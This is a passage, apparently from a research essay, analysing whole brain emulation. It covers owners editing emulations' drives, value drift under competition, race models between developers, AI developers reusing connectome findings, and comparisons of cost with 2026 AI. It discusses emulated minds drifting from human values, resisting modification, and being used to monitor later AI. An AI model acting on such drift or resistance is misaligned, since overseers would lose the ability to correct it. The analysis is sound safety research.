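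The single-gene variation that affects cognitive style shows that a tiny change can have a measurable effect, which is encouraging for anyone searching for tweaks. But people with either version of the gene live ordinary lives, and the example doesn't show how to make anyone more productive.

The effects of sleep loss are evidence for Hanson's limits. People who go without sleep form lasting memories poorly, because the brain uses that time to consolidate what it has learned. An owner who didn't know this and deleted sleep to gain the third or so of the day it takes up would damage the worker. The owner could avoid the problem by restoring a rested copy each morning, but only for jobs in which the worker doesn't need to remember anything from the day before.

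Brain injuries suggest that owners could remove a good deal of an emulation. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out that people who have had strokes lose some functions and keep others, so an emulation with missing parts might still work. Some children even learn to speak and walk after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. But patients recover partly because the remaining tissue reorganises itself, which requires plasticity. An owner who had already removed plasticity to save money could not count on the same recovery. Injuries are also no guide to adding parts. According to the thread, there is no precedent for adding a section to an existing brain, although this should be easier in software than in living tissue.

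In a 1994 essay, Hanson describes brain states as stable against small disturbances, and gives this as one reason to expect that a good enough model of the brain exists. But he also expects early uploads to go mad or attempt suicide if the models get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Both could be true if the brain tolerates random noise in many places but depends heavily on a few systems.

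The evidence suggests that an owner could change what an emulation wants more easily than how well it thinks. That would be enough for a Boss who mainly cares about focus and obedience. It would also be bad for safety, because the reason to trust a faithful emulation was that it would have a person's motives. If Byrnes is right about where human drives come from, an engineer might even adjust them without altering the parts of the emulation that do the thinking.

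### Competition and traits that do not pay

Salamon warns that emulations could enhance their own minds but that, once editing starts, "the brains can become inhuman fast". The talk doesn't explain how this would happen. One possibility is that small changes accumulate. Suppose each tweak has a 99.9% chance of leaving a worker's concern for other people intact, and that the risks are independent. A worker with ten tweaks would very probably be fine. If an owner applied all 1,000 of the tweaks in Hanson's economy to the same worker, the chance would fall to 37%:

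0.999¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The figures are illustrative, and Hanson doesn't say that one worker would have every tweak. But they show how an owner could reasonably approve each change and still end up with a very different mind. Testing the worker only after each change would make this worse if each test compared it with the previous version instead of the original person.

Competition could also remove human traits systematically. Salamon cites Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which considers a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally accompany them. Bostrom suggests that humour, music and play may have evolved partly as ways of showing off one's abilities that take time and effort. If an employer can measure those abilities directly, a worker gains nothing from the display, and a rival without the trait can do the same job for less. At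 the extreme, Bostrom imagines a complex, advanced economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

Competition might still preserve some good traits. Hanson expects productive emulations to be more conscientious and agreeable than people today, and Eth notes that Hanson's book gives at least weak evidence that they would also be more trustworthy and law-abiding. Those traits help people work together, so employers have a reason to keep them. But employers might keep only the parts that affect the work. A manager can easily tell whether a worker cooperates with the team, but not so easily whether it would refuse to help the firm harm a stranger. The firm may also prefer a worker that wouldn't refuse.

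The emulations might object to being altered. Eth argues that they would try to avoid becoming agents they didn't want to be, even though every modification would carry some risk of changing their values. This is a safeguard if they control their own code, but a much weaker one if an employer does, because the employer can copy somebody else who is willing. The employer could also reload an emulation from before it refused and reword the request until a copy agreed.

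## What does competition between developers add?

Most of the incentives described so far would exist even if only one company were working on emulations. Competition adds two more. A project that wants to finish first may skip work on fidelity, and AI developers with no interest in emulating anyone may use a careful project's tools and findings for their own purposes.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

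score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

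Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. If it accepts second place, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the leader can keep safety no higher than 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it kept safety at 0.3, the follower would drop to just under 0.2 and win, because it prefers an 80% risk of disaster to certain defeat. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can keep safety at 0.5. The follower could still win by dropping to just under 0.4, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 it expects from letting the leader win.

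Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
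| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Reducing enmity between teams always makes them safer, and adding teams usually makes them less safe. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to give up most of its precautions, while a team without any such knowledge cannot tell whether it needs to.

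Later work complicates this result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that some analyses of AI races assume each firm makes a single, final decision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can check what the other is doing. Secrecy may therefore help teams that cannot cooperate but harm those that could. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

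People may also behave worse than the formula predicts. In the two-team example, the follower accepts second place, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. However, the experimental race was short, the risks were private to each player, and the result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

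### Applying the model to emulations

The model from Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to emulations by treating "safety" as work on fidelity, although they do not discuss emulations themselves. Suppose two companies each have a human emulation that cannot yet learn. One could spend years measuring the learning rules in cultured neurons, while the other trains a substitute for those rules in a few months. Even if both would prefer a faithful model, each has a reason to train the substitute before the other does.

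The model fits emulations badly in two other ways. Its precautions only slow a team down, but work on learning rules also makes an emulation more capable, so a race could encourage teams to do some of that work crudely. In the model, more safety always reduces the risk, but on Eth's curve a system can become more dangerous as it becomes more like a brain.

The model also has a single winner, whereas an emulation company could sell partial brain models for years, and a slower rival could enter the market later with a better one. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, while an unfaithful emulation might mainly harm outsiders or the emulated person. A company that ignored those harms would take even fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

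### Are emulation projects racing?

Developers show little sign of racing each other yet. The field is small, and its researchers build on one another's work, as Eon did with its fly emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that all the data they refer to is publicly available for further research and development.

The 90% risk in the example came from only two teams, so a small field can still be dangerous. How the teams treat each other matters more than how many there are. Sharing data lets followers catch up, which reduces the leader's safety margin, but it may also reduce enmity. If sharing cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity from 1 to 0.2, the leader could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.5. If enmity stayed at 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1.

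This could change if somebody produced a convincing mouse emulation and investors began to see a human one as worth competing for. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open methods. They argue that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

### Uptake by AI developers

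Open data is also available to people outside the field. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* bases its main argument on this, without assuming that anyone on the emulation project is careless or greedy. The post's author hopes that an emulated person could improve their own mind and protect humanity from dangerous AI. To do this, the emulation would need abilities that AI systems did not yet have. A project close to success would therefore already have put some of those abilities into a computer, or at least have the tools to do so. AI developers are especially good at finding uses for such abilities and tools, and they have no reason to keep the result human. They could add ordinary training and stop once the result was useful.

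One commenter on the post was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that while the project was moving on to humans, somebody else could take the mouse emulation, or rebuild it by similar methods, then enlarge its cortex many times over and train it. The project would struggle to prevent this by refusing to sell its models unless it worked in secret, because staff change jobs and knowing that a method works helps others reproduce it. The post argues that some AI safety research has already had a similar effect, speeding up AI without showing how to make it safe.

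AI researchers pick up brain data quickly. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) used the unaltered connectome of a newly hatched fruit fly larva to recognise images and solve chess puzzles, and suggests trying larger connectomes, eventually including the human one. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the pattern of connections from an adult male fly's nervous system but retrained their strengths for new tasks, including language. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) turned the fly's visual wiring into a family of image-recognition networks. None of these projects needed an emulation. Flourish is already looking for true brain-inspired algorithms, which Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories describes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) as "right around the corner" thanks to full connectomes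 and other advances.

It is less clear that a brain's real wiring improves performance. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared a network with the fly's real wiring to randomised networks with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. The real wiring did best on tasks such as recognising colours and shapes and judging the number of objects. But *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* cites an earlier comparison in which random wiring did about as well. In another comparison, much of the real wiring's apparent advantage disappeared when the random networks had the same starting values and the same number of connections per neuron. Beating a random network is also much easier than beating the best conventional AI.

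### Has neuroscience helped AI before?

The post's author concedes that neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't yet progressed far enough to offer much. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, likewise finds that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

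The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives neuroscience more credit for the early years of AI. Artificial networks store information in the strengths of their connections, as brains do, and the layout of the visual cortex inspired a type of network widely used for images. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, owes much less to the brain. It has no internal sense of time, and its central operation multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be difficult for neurons. The essay also points out that engineers know every connection in ChatGPT but still do not deeply understand how it works, so a complete map of a brain might not explain much either.

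That last point is a weaker objection to the post than it first appears. A developer who copies part of a brain and then trains the copy does not need to understand it, just as engineers can improve a chatbot without knowing how it works. The historical record is also hard to interpret, because we would expect AI to have gained little from neuroscience so far whether neuroscience has nothing to offer or its useful discoveries are still to come. Now that complete wiring maps exist, the fly studies are an early test, and their results are mixed.

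*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to put a number on the effect. Counting generously, it credits neuroscience with about 20% of the major advances over the whole history of deep learning, 5% over the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. It settles on 3% as an average for the future, although it considers zero the likeliest single value. Spending $100 million on emulation would add about 7% to a year's research on how brains compute. The expected effect is therefore

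0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.002 years, or about 0.8 days

Even with the memo's highest assumptions, which allow for a rare breakthrough from neuroscience, the investment would bring advanced AI forward by only about four days.

This is good evidence that a modest investment would do little harm on average, but weaker evidence about a project that succeeds. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion project, within Schons's range for a first human emulation, would speed up AI by about eight months. The memo also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than the average dollar spent on related neuroscience. The post disputes this because an emulation project has to reproduce whatever makes brains capable. If $100 million raised the chance of a discovery worth five years of AI progress by one percentage point, the expected effect would be 18 days. Nobody has evidence for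 that percentage point, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on rare successes.

Another objection in the comments is that AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The author replies that this also undermines the case for emulation, because an emulated person who could do nothing that AI can't could not protect anyone from AI. This reply works against people who want emulations for their abilities, but less well against those who want them for their values or identity. A project could produce a trustworthy person of ordinary intelligence without producing anything AI developers want.

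### Which findings would carry over?

Wiley reports that the emulation researchers Koene and Sandberg also discussed whether their work would help AI, and doubted that it would help much. One possible reason is that a project can in principle copy a brain without understanding it. But a project that has to guess at missing mechanisms and test them will learn something about how the brain works. Salamon observes that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon leaves open the important question of whether they speed up emulation or AI more.

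In a comment on the post, Byrnes argues that a complete connectome would add little to what AI developers can already learn about the cortex, because neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it is more useful for working out what an animal knows than how it learns. Large language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so Byrnes worries mainly about research into how brains work out something new. The post's author agrees that a project limited to wiring maps is less worrying, but thinks that publishing a connectome would still make a partial emulation significantly easier to build.

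If Byrnes is right, the risk of uptake comes mostly from research on learning rules. A faithful emulation needs those rules, so a project to build one could not avoid the risk by leaving them out.

### What a lead would be worth

Competition also provides one of the main arguments for wanting a careful project to finish first. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a similar race had faithful emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than a living brain, the emulations would experience those four years as 4,000 and could use that time to make advanced AI safe.

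Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 talk, lists other advantages. People could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions for them in advance. Fast emulations could monitor later, less human AI systems. They would also have more thinking time per unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over building ever larger systems and seeing what happens.

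The speed is doubtful because all the chips must finish one update before starting the next, 10,000 times per simulated second. The 2026 memo's limit of about five times normal speed comes from this requirement. With about 20,000 chips, the neurons alone take 11 microseconds per update. Ten times normal speed would leave only ten microseconds per update, and 1,000 times would leave a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than it takes to send a message between chips. At the memo's limit, an emulation could run through about 20 simulated years in four calendar years.

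At the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, those 20 years would cost about $1.4 billion for each emulation. Ten emulations would do 200 person-years of work, the same as 50 ordinary researchers over the four years. The emulations would still have an advantage on problems that one mind has to work through for a long time, but a much smaller one than they would have with 4,000 years.

A partial emulation without plasticity would lose even this, because it could not build on what it had worked out the day before. One commenter on the post suggests using many "snapshots", each of which would behave like a person for a short time and answer part of a larger question. The post's author asks how an emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds would improve on a modern AI, which can work for longer.

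A model with slightly wrong learning rules would have a different problem, because its errors would have more time to accumulate over a longer working life. Suppose it had a 1% chance each year of drifting away from its original values. There would be an 18% chance that it had drifted after 20 years, and it would almost certainly have drifted after 4,000. The other advantages Salamon describes also depend on fidelity, since knowledge of human psychology is a poor guide to a mind that is no longer quite human.

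The leader would also have to test whether its emulation still had the values that were the reason for building it. At five times normal speed, observing ten years of the emulation's behaviour would take two years, half of the four-year lead. A leader that skipped the test could put the emulation to work on safety two years earlier, but would not know whether it had those values.

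## Does cheaper conventional AI remove the incentive?

Conventional AI removes most of the incentive to sell emulations as workers. A customer who wants a report has no reason to pay for a simulated brain when a language model will write one for a few cents. Where the language model fails, a living person is still much cheaper than an emulated one. But companies can profit from brain data without selling emulated labour, and cheap AI makes some uses of that data more valuable.

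### The price of an hour's work

The 2026 memo estimates that running a human emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, the rent on some 20,000 chips. The emulation would think at one to five times the speed of a living person, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, which makes emulated work 40 to 200 times as expensive.

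These figures are for an emulation that works every hour the owner pays for. If it worked 12 hours of each day it experienced, as Hanson expects, the cost per hour of work would double, unless the owner kept reloading a rested copy. The result is similar in the memo's cheapest case, 10,000 chips at $20,000 an hour. With half as many chips, each one has to update twice as many neurons. By the memo's arithmetic, this limits the emulation to about four times normal speed, so an hour's work would cost $5,000, still 25 times the professional's rate.

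The gap with AI is far wider. The memo's example is a 2,000-word document, which a language model writes in about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments it produces. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so the document would cost 15 cents. An emulated writer who took four hours at normal speed would cost $160,000, about a million times as much. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because current models often produce many more tokens while reasoning than appear in the answer. If the model needed ten times as many tokens and the emulation ran at five times normal speed, the model would cost $1.50 and the emulation $32,000, still about 20,000 times as much.

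There are also too few chips for a large emulated workforce. The memo uses an outside forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, those chips could run 2,000 emulations, so a workforce of a million copies would need 500 times as many.

### What AI can do in late 2026

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and the model solved them for less than $3 each on average. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents on longer projects that cover physics research from start to finish. At its highest effort setting, the same model's average run took 1.7 hours and cost $27, which would pay for about two and a half seconds of running an emulation.

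AI is less reliable at varied commercial work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name and scores between 18% and 21% for the other models in the comparison.

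Even the best of these models fails on most of the projects. That doesn't leave a market for emulations, because a client whose project is too hard for AI can hire a freelancer. An emulated worker would be worth its cost only if it could do something that neither an AI nor an affordable person could do.

### Why distillation may not help

An owner could try to cut the cost by distilling the emulation into a smaller network. According to the memo, even distilled emulations will probably lose to AI built for the task, because the brain isn't an efficient design for a computer. The brain is made of living cells, which restricted the learning methods that could evolve. Much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. The brain also seems to have far more synapses than it needs for the amount of experience it learns from.

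A distilled network that faithfully reproduced a person's thinking would keep some of this waste. The owner could remove more of it by copying less of the person, but would eventually be left with an ordinary AI trained using an extremely expensive emulation.

The table compares the cost of eight hours of expert work. The distillation row is hypothetical and assumes that a distilled emulation could run on the amount of computing that Carlsmith thought would match the brain's performance.

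| Worker | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full emulation | $64,000–$320,000 |
| Skilled person | $1,600 |
| Distilled emulation | $160–$2,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra, for one physics problem | Under $3 |

Distillation could therefore make an emulation cheaper than a person, but not cheaper than AI at anything AI does well, and AI does particularly well on physics problems with definite answers. If someone could make a distilled emulation that cost $20 an hour, it would be a bargain for the freelance projects that AI still fails. The memo replies that AI is unlikely to stop improving just as emulation becomes possible, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes that hard to dispute.

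### The older forecasts

Much of the literature on emulated workers was written when it was reasonable to think emulation might arrive first. Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* and his book *The Age of Em* both assume that emulation arrives before any equally capable AI built by other means. Bostrom and Eth treated the order as an open question. According to Foresight Institute, people in earlier discussions generally assumed emulation was a long way off but were very unsure about AI, and by 2023 many expected AI sooner than they had before. A few participants at its workshop that year were still optimistic about emulation. McIntyre thought someone might upload a human brain within five years, partly because transformers might learn the structure of the brain as they had learned language.

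Emulation was once attractive because it would let developers copy intelligence without understanding it. Developers can also build large language models without that understanding, and they need only text and chips, not microscopes or cultured neurons.

The memo's forecast now has almost no overlap between the likely dates for the two technologies. Even if AI with human-level general abilities arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would, by the memo's estimate, take at least another six months, and more realistically over a year. Researchers would have to wait for neurons to mature, test the method on a mouse and then scan a human brain, mostly in that order.

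The memo's comparison with human wages uses today's chip prices, so it is weaker than the memo suggests if emulation instead arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons estimates. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour today would cost about $40 after 20 years. If the cost halved every four years, it would be $1,250. Emulated workers could then compete with people, but they would be no closer to competing with AI, because cheaper chips would reduce the cost of AI too.

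### Checking the one-day estimate

The memo's estimate that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only 0.8 days comes from a simple formula. Let p be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, X the investment, S the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience and T the number of years until advanced AI. Neuroscience then accounts for pT years of progress, and the investment makes up X/(ST) of the neuroscience. Multiplying them gives

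time saved = pT × X/(ST) = pX/S

T cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, which isn't quite realistic. If advanced AI is three years away, a laboratory that opens next year may produce nothing in time to affect it, and the formula overstates the effect.

The value of S is uncertain. The appendix uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year for this step, but $2 billion to $4 billion a few paragraphs earlier, and the main text gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The choice doesn't matter much. With p at the memo's central 3%, the time saved ranges from about six hours to just over two days. With the lowest spending figure and the memo's highest value of p, 10%, it is about a week.

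The memo's 10% figure assumes a one-in-five chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something worth five years of AI progress, or one year per decade on average. The memo supports its lower central figure by comparing budgets. The AI industry spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, so AI companies would be foolish not to fund neuroscience if it were worth much more to AI than its small budget suggests. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because academic neuroscientists publish their results, and companies have little reason to pay for discoveries they can read about for free, however useful they are.

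Even if the memo's estimate is about right, an effect too small to noticeably change when advanced AI arrives may still be profitable.

### Brain findings as an ingredient of AI

A company such as Flourish could sell any methods it found for improving AI to the companies whose conventional AI makes emulated workers uneconomic, rather than compete with them. Those methods would become more valuable as the world spent more on AI.

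A rough calculation shows how much a one-day lead could be worth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, one day of progress reduces the computing needed by about 0.3%. Renting the equivalent of 40 million H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 billion. If the same saving applied to all of that computing, being one day ahead would be worth about $2 billion a year, or 20 times the $100 million investment. No single company would collect the whole benefit, and much of the computing goes to running AI, where methods may improve at a different rate. Still, the commercial motive could be strong even if the effect on dates is as small as the memo suggests.

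By the same estimate, such a discovery might not stay valuable for long. At a threefold improvement each year, ordinary research would take less than eight months to match a method that halved the cost of training. A finding from the brain has to arrive before engineers, or their AI systems, reach the same saving another way. It could keep its value for longer if it combined with their improvements or solved a problem they could not. Continual learning might be such a problem. Scher and colleagues take people's ability to learn from little data as a sign that better methods exist, but that ability doesn't show that studying brains is the quickest way to find them.

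The main concern of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is that AI developers will use findings from that research. Cheap conventional AI doesn't remove this concern, because its developers are the ones who would use the findings.

Some partial models are alternatives to experiments rather than to workers. A model of one brain region, at an estimated $400 an hour, is a poor substitute for an office worker, but a drug company might find it much cheaper than months of animal tests. Conventional AI could still reduce demand for such models by predicting a drug's effects from existing data.

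### Buyers who want a particular person

The memo accepts that an emulation could have value where the buyer specifically needs a human, such as a particular individual with their own identity or values. Someone who wants to survive death, or to have a dead parent back, will not accept a conventional AI as a substitute, even if it is cheaper and more capable.

At present prices, the product would have very few such customers. Running one emulation continuously would cost $350 million a year. A family that ran a parent for one day a month would pay about $11.5 million a year, plus a share of the scan's cost. The product might also disappoint, because an upload with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane", according to the memo.

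These buyers have the strongest reason to insist on fidelity, but some might settle for less. A chatbot trained on a parent's letters and recordings costs very little, and a bereaved customer may not be able to tell whether a more expensive product advertised as an upload is closer to the original. Conventional AI competes even in this market, by offering an imitation to people who cannot afford a copy.

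### If governments limited conventional AI

The objection assumes that developers remain free to improve conventional AI. A pause would change that, and the memo describes a global moratorium as the most favourable case for emulation, though an unlikely one. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a moratorium, which makes the chance of both 1%.

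The effect of a limit on AI would depend on what it covered. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on AI systems above a computing threshold. Under such a rule, developers would compete to get more ability out of each permitted operation. A method that learned ten times as much from the same computing would be worth as much as a tenfold increase in the cap, whether or not it was borrowed from the brain.

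Scher and colleagues drafted a much broader agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, whatever its design, so it would seem to include emulations. They chose a broad definition partly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new approaches that the ban didn't cover.

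The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It is unclear how these limits would apply to a brain emulation. Its developer would have trained it only if they had used training to fill in synapses they hadn't measured. But the draft also counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method as training, and a brain with plasticity arguably does this constantly. At the memo's central figure of 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, an emulation that learned as it ran would pass the lower limit in under five hours and the upper one in 19 days. Running an emulation without plasticity might never count as training, so the rule could give developers another reason to leave plasticity out.

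The rules on research leave a similar gap. The draft would restrict methods that greatly reduce the computing needed to train general-purpose AI, and these probably include what Flourish hopes to find. But the draft's notes list connectomics and brain-inspired AI only as fields that governments might restrict later, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Medical and scientific research could continue. A company could therefore keep mapping brains during a pause and wait to see whether the rules changed.

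Neither proposal is law, and neither specifies how a pause would apply to every kind of brain-derived system. The claim that limits on conventional AI would move money towards these systems is therefore an inference.

Emulated workers would gain less from a pause than brain-inspired methods would. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so an emulation would still have to compete with models that solve physics problems for $3, as well as with human workers. The pause would also have to last until emulation is ready, which may take 20 years. A pause by the United States alone would be too short, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want a global halt that could continue for decades. If that halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

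Research on smaller brains would be easier to continue and harder to police. Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternatives to machine learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Their draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the number of chips needed is proportional to the number of neurons, 16 H100s could run a model of about 70 million neurons, slightly fewer than a mouse has.

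## Why do some advise against speeding up emulation research?

The advice against speeding up emulation research comes mostly from people who would like an emulation to exist. They think a faithful copy of a decent person would be safer than most other advanced AI. But a project to make one would produce useful findings and parts that could be sold years before it produced a faithful copy, and companies such as Flourish already want them. Funders therefore have to weigh a small chance of a very good result against a larger chance of helping somebody build something worse.

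### The 2011 workshop

In 2011, Salamon reported the results of an informal poll taken at the workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a yearly conference run by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AI with human-level general abilities. According to one attendee, the only people who disagreed were trying to build such an AI themselves and were not working on making it safe.

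A two-day workshop after the 2011 conference considered whether to speed up the technologies that whole brain emulation (WBE) needs. The best guess in its report was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech". The workshop relied on expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for their judgement when there is too little data to calculate an answer. The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if conventional AI came first, whether or not its developers had designed it to be safe. Those low odds seem to favour emulation, but according to the report, neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation did.

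The other considerations were roughly balanced, so the group decided based on timelines. It reasoned that a push on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and that their earlier arrival would probably make a good outcome less likely. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in the design of the elicitation and presented its conclusion as provisional.

In an online comment to Gwern Branwen, someone writing as a member of the group said the main surprise of the workshops was that everyone wished uploads could come first. But the group saw no way to get faithful uploads without first getting neuromorphic AI, which would have "neither a human upbringing, nor high-fidelity human emotions".

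One reader of the report doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that knowing how a neuron works brings a developer no closer to an intelligent machine than knowing how a transistor works. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence, whereas nobody designed transistors for that purpose. Developers also have a working brain to imitate, and some of its subsystems are simpler than the whole. These are reasons brain research could help AI, but they don't show that neuromorphic AI would arrive before an emulation.

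The 14% estimate does not support the group's advice by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 40% if emulation comes first and 5% if neuromorphic AI does, compared with the estimated 14% for conventional AI. Each percentage point of probability that faster emulation research moves from conventional AI to emulation then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.26 points, while each point it moves to neuromorphic AI lowers that chance by 0.09. Speeding up the research is then worthwhile if it moves at least about one point to emulation for every three it moves to neuromorphic AI.

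If the group had given conventional AI a 35% chance of going well, the same push would have needed to move six points to emulation for every one to neuromorphic AI. Pessimism about conventional AI makes emulation a better gamble, because there is less to lose. To advise against the gamble, the group had to believe that a push would mostly produce neuromorphic AI, or that the lost time mattered a lot.

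The argument about time also applies to conventional AI. The institute accepted this and recommended against speeding up either technology. But the argument is now a weaker objection to a modest emulation project. If $100 million brings advanced AI forward by less than a day, as the 2026 memo estimates, the lost time is a poor reason not to fund the project. It remains a better reason not to fund a project that costs tens of billions, or one that seems unusually likely to discover how brains learn.

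### Which research would the money buy?

Salamon asked which of emulation's three main inputs a funder could speed up. Computer hardware is hard to influence. Brain imaging can be automated, and some efforts had already succeeded. That left computational neuroscience, which interprets the images, as the most likely bottleneck and a place where more research funding could help.

It is hard to help emulation without also helping neuromorphic AI. Developers need computational neuroscience to interpret the pictures that faster microscopes produce. Funding that field would therefore do the most for emulation, but it may also do the most for rivals such as neuromorphic AI.

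Salamon also pointed out that emulation would not be a stable end state. If human researchers can design an advanced AI, emulated researchers could design one faster. A world with emulations would therefore still build such an AI unless it found a lasting way to stop the research. Emulation could, however, put the world in a better position to face the same problem.

A participant in the online discussion of the 2011 report doubted even that, because faster minds would give reckless researchers as much extra time to think as careful ones. Another participant answered that whoever controlled the emulations would have no strong reason to hurry towards a new kind of AI, because it would offer little they didn't already have. That is plausible for a single owner with a secure lead, but less so for several companies, each of which might expect a rival to go first.

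### Why partial success might be the worst result

The 2026 post that calls emulation research harmful by default also accepts that success would be good. An emulated person could be corrupted by power or damage their own values while trying to improve their mind, but the author thinks the danger from other AI is great enough to justify these risks. The post's objection is to what happens before emulation succeeds.

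According to the post, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. A project that makes any real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than beyond it. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how to count the problems. They describe a curve on which harm grows with progress and turns into benefit only near completion. This resembles Eth's J-curve, except that the horizontal axis shows a project's progress, and most of the harm comes from what other developers do with its results.

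The post describes how a project might avoid a stage in which it has only partial brain data. A team could spend 95% of its time designing and building a scanner, collect no brain data during that time, and then obtain everything at once. Until then, it would have almost nothing for AI developers to take. The author thinks this is possible in principle but very unlikely, because brain data normally arrives gradually. Early results are expensive, noisy and incomplete, and later ones are cheaper and better.

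Some parts of a brain are also harder to study than others because they are tiny, rare or slow to change. A bigger budget would let a project reproduce more parts, but unless the budget were enormous, the money would probably run out before the project got to the hardest ones. By then the project might have reproduced many of the features that make a brain capable.

The author thinks emulation projects are more dangerous than ordinary neuroscience, which is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon because most neuroscientists aren't trying to reproduce intelligence in a computer. An emulation project has to try, so it would choose the experiments that reveal how to make a computer do what a brain does. AI developers would be most interested in those same experiments.

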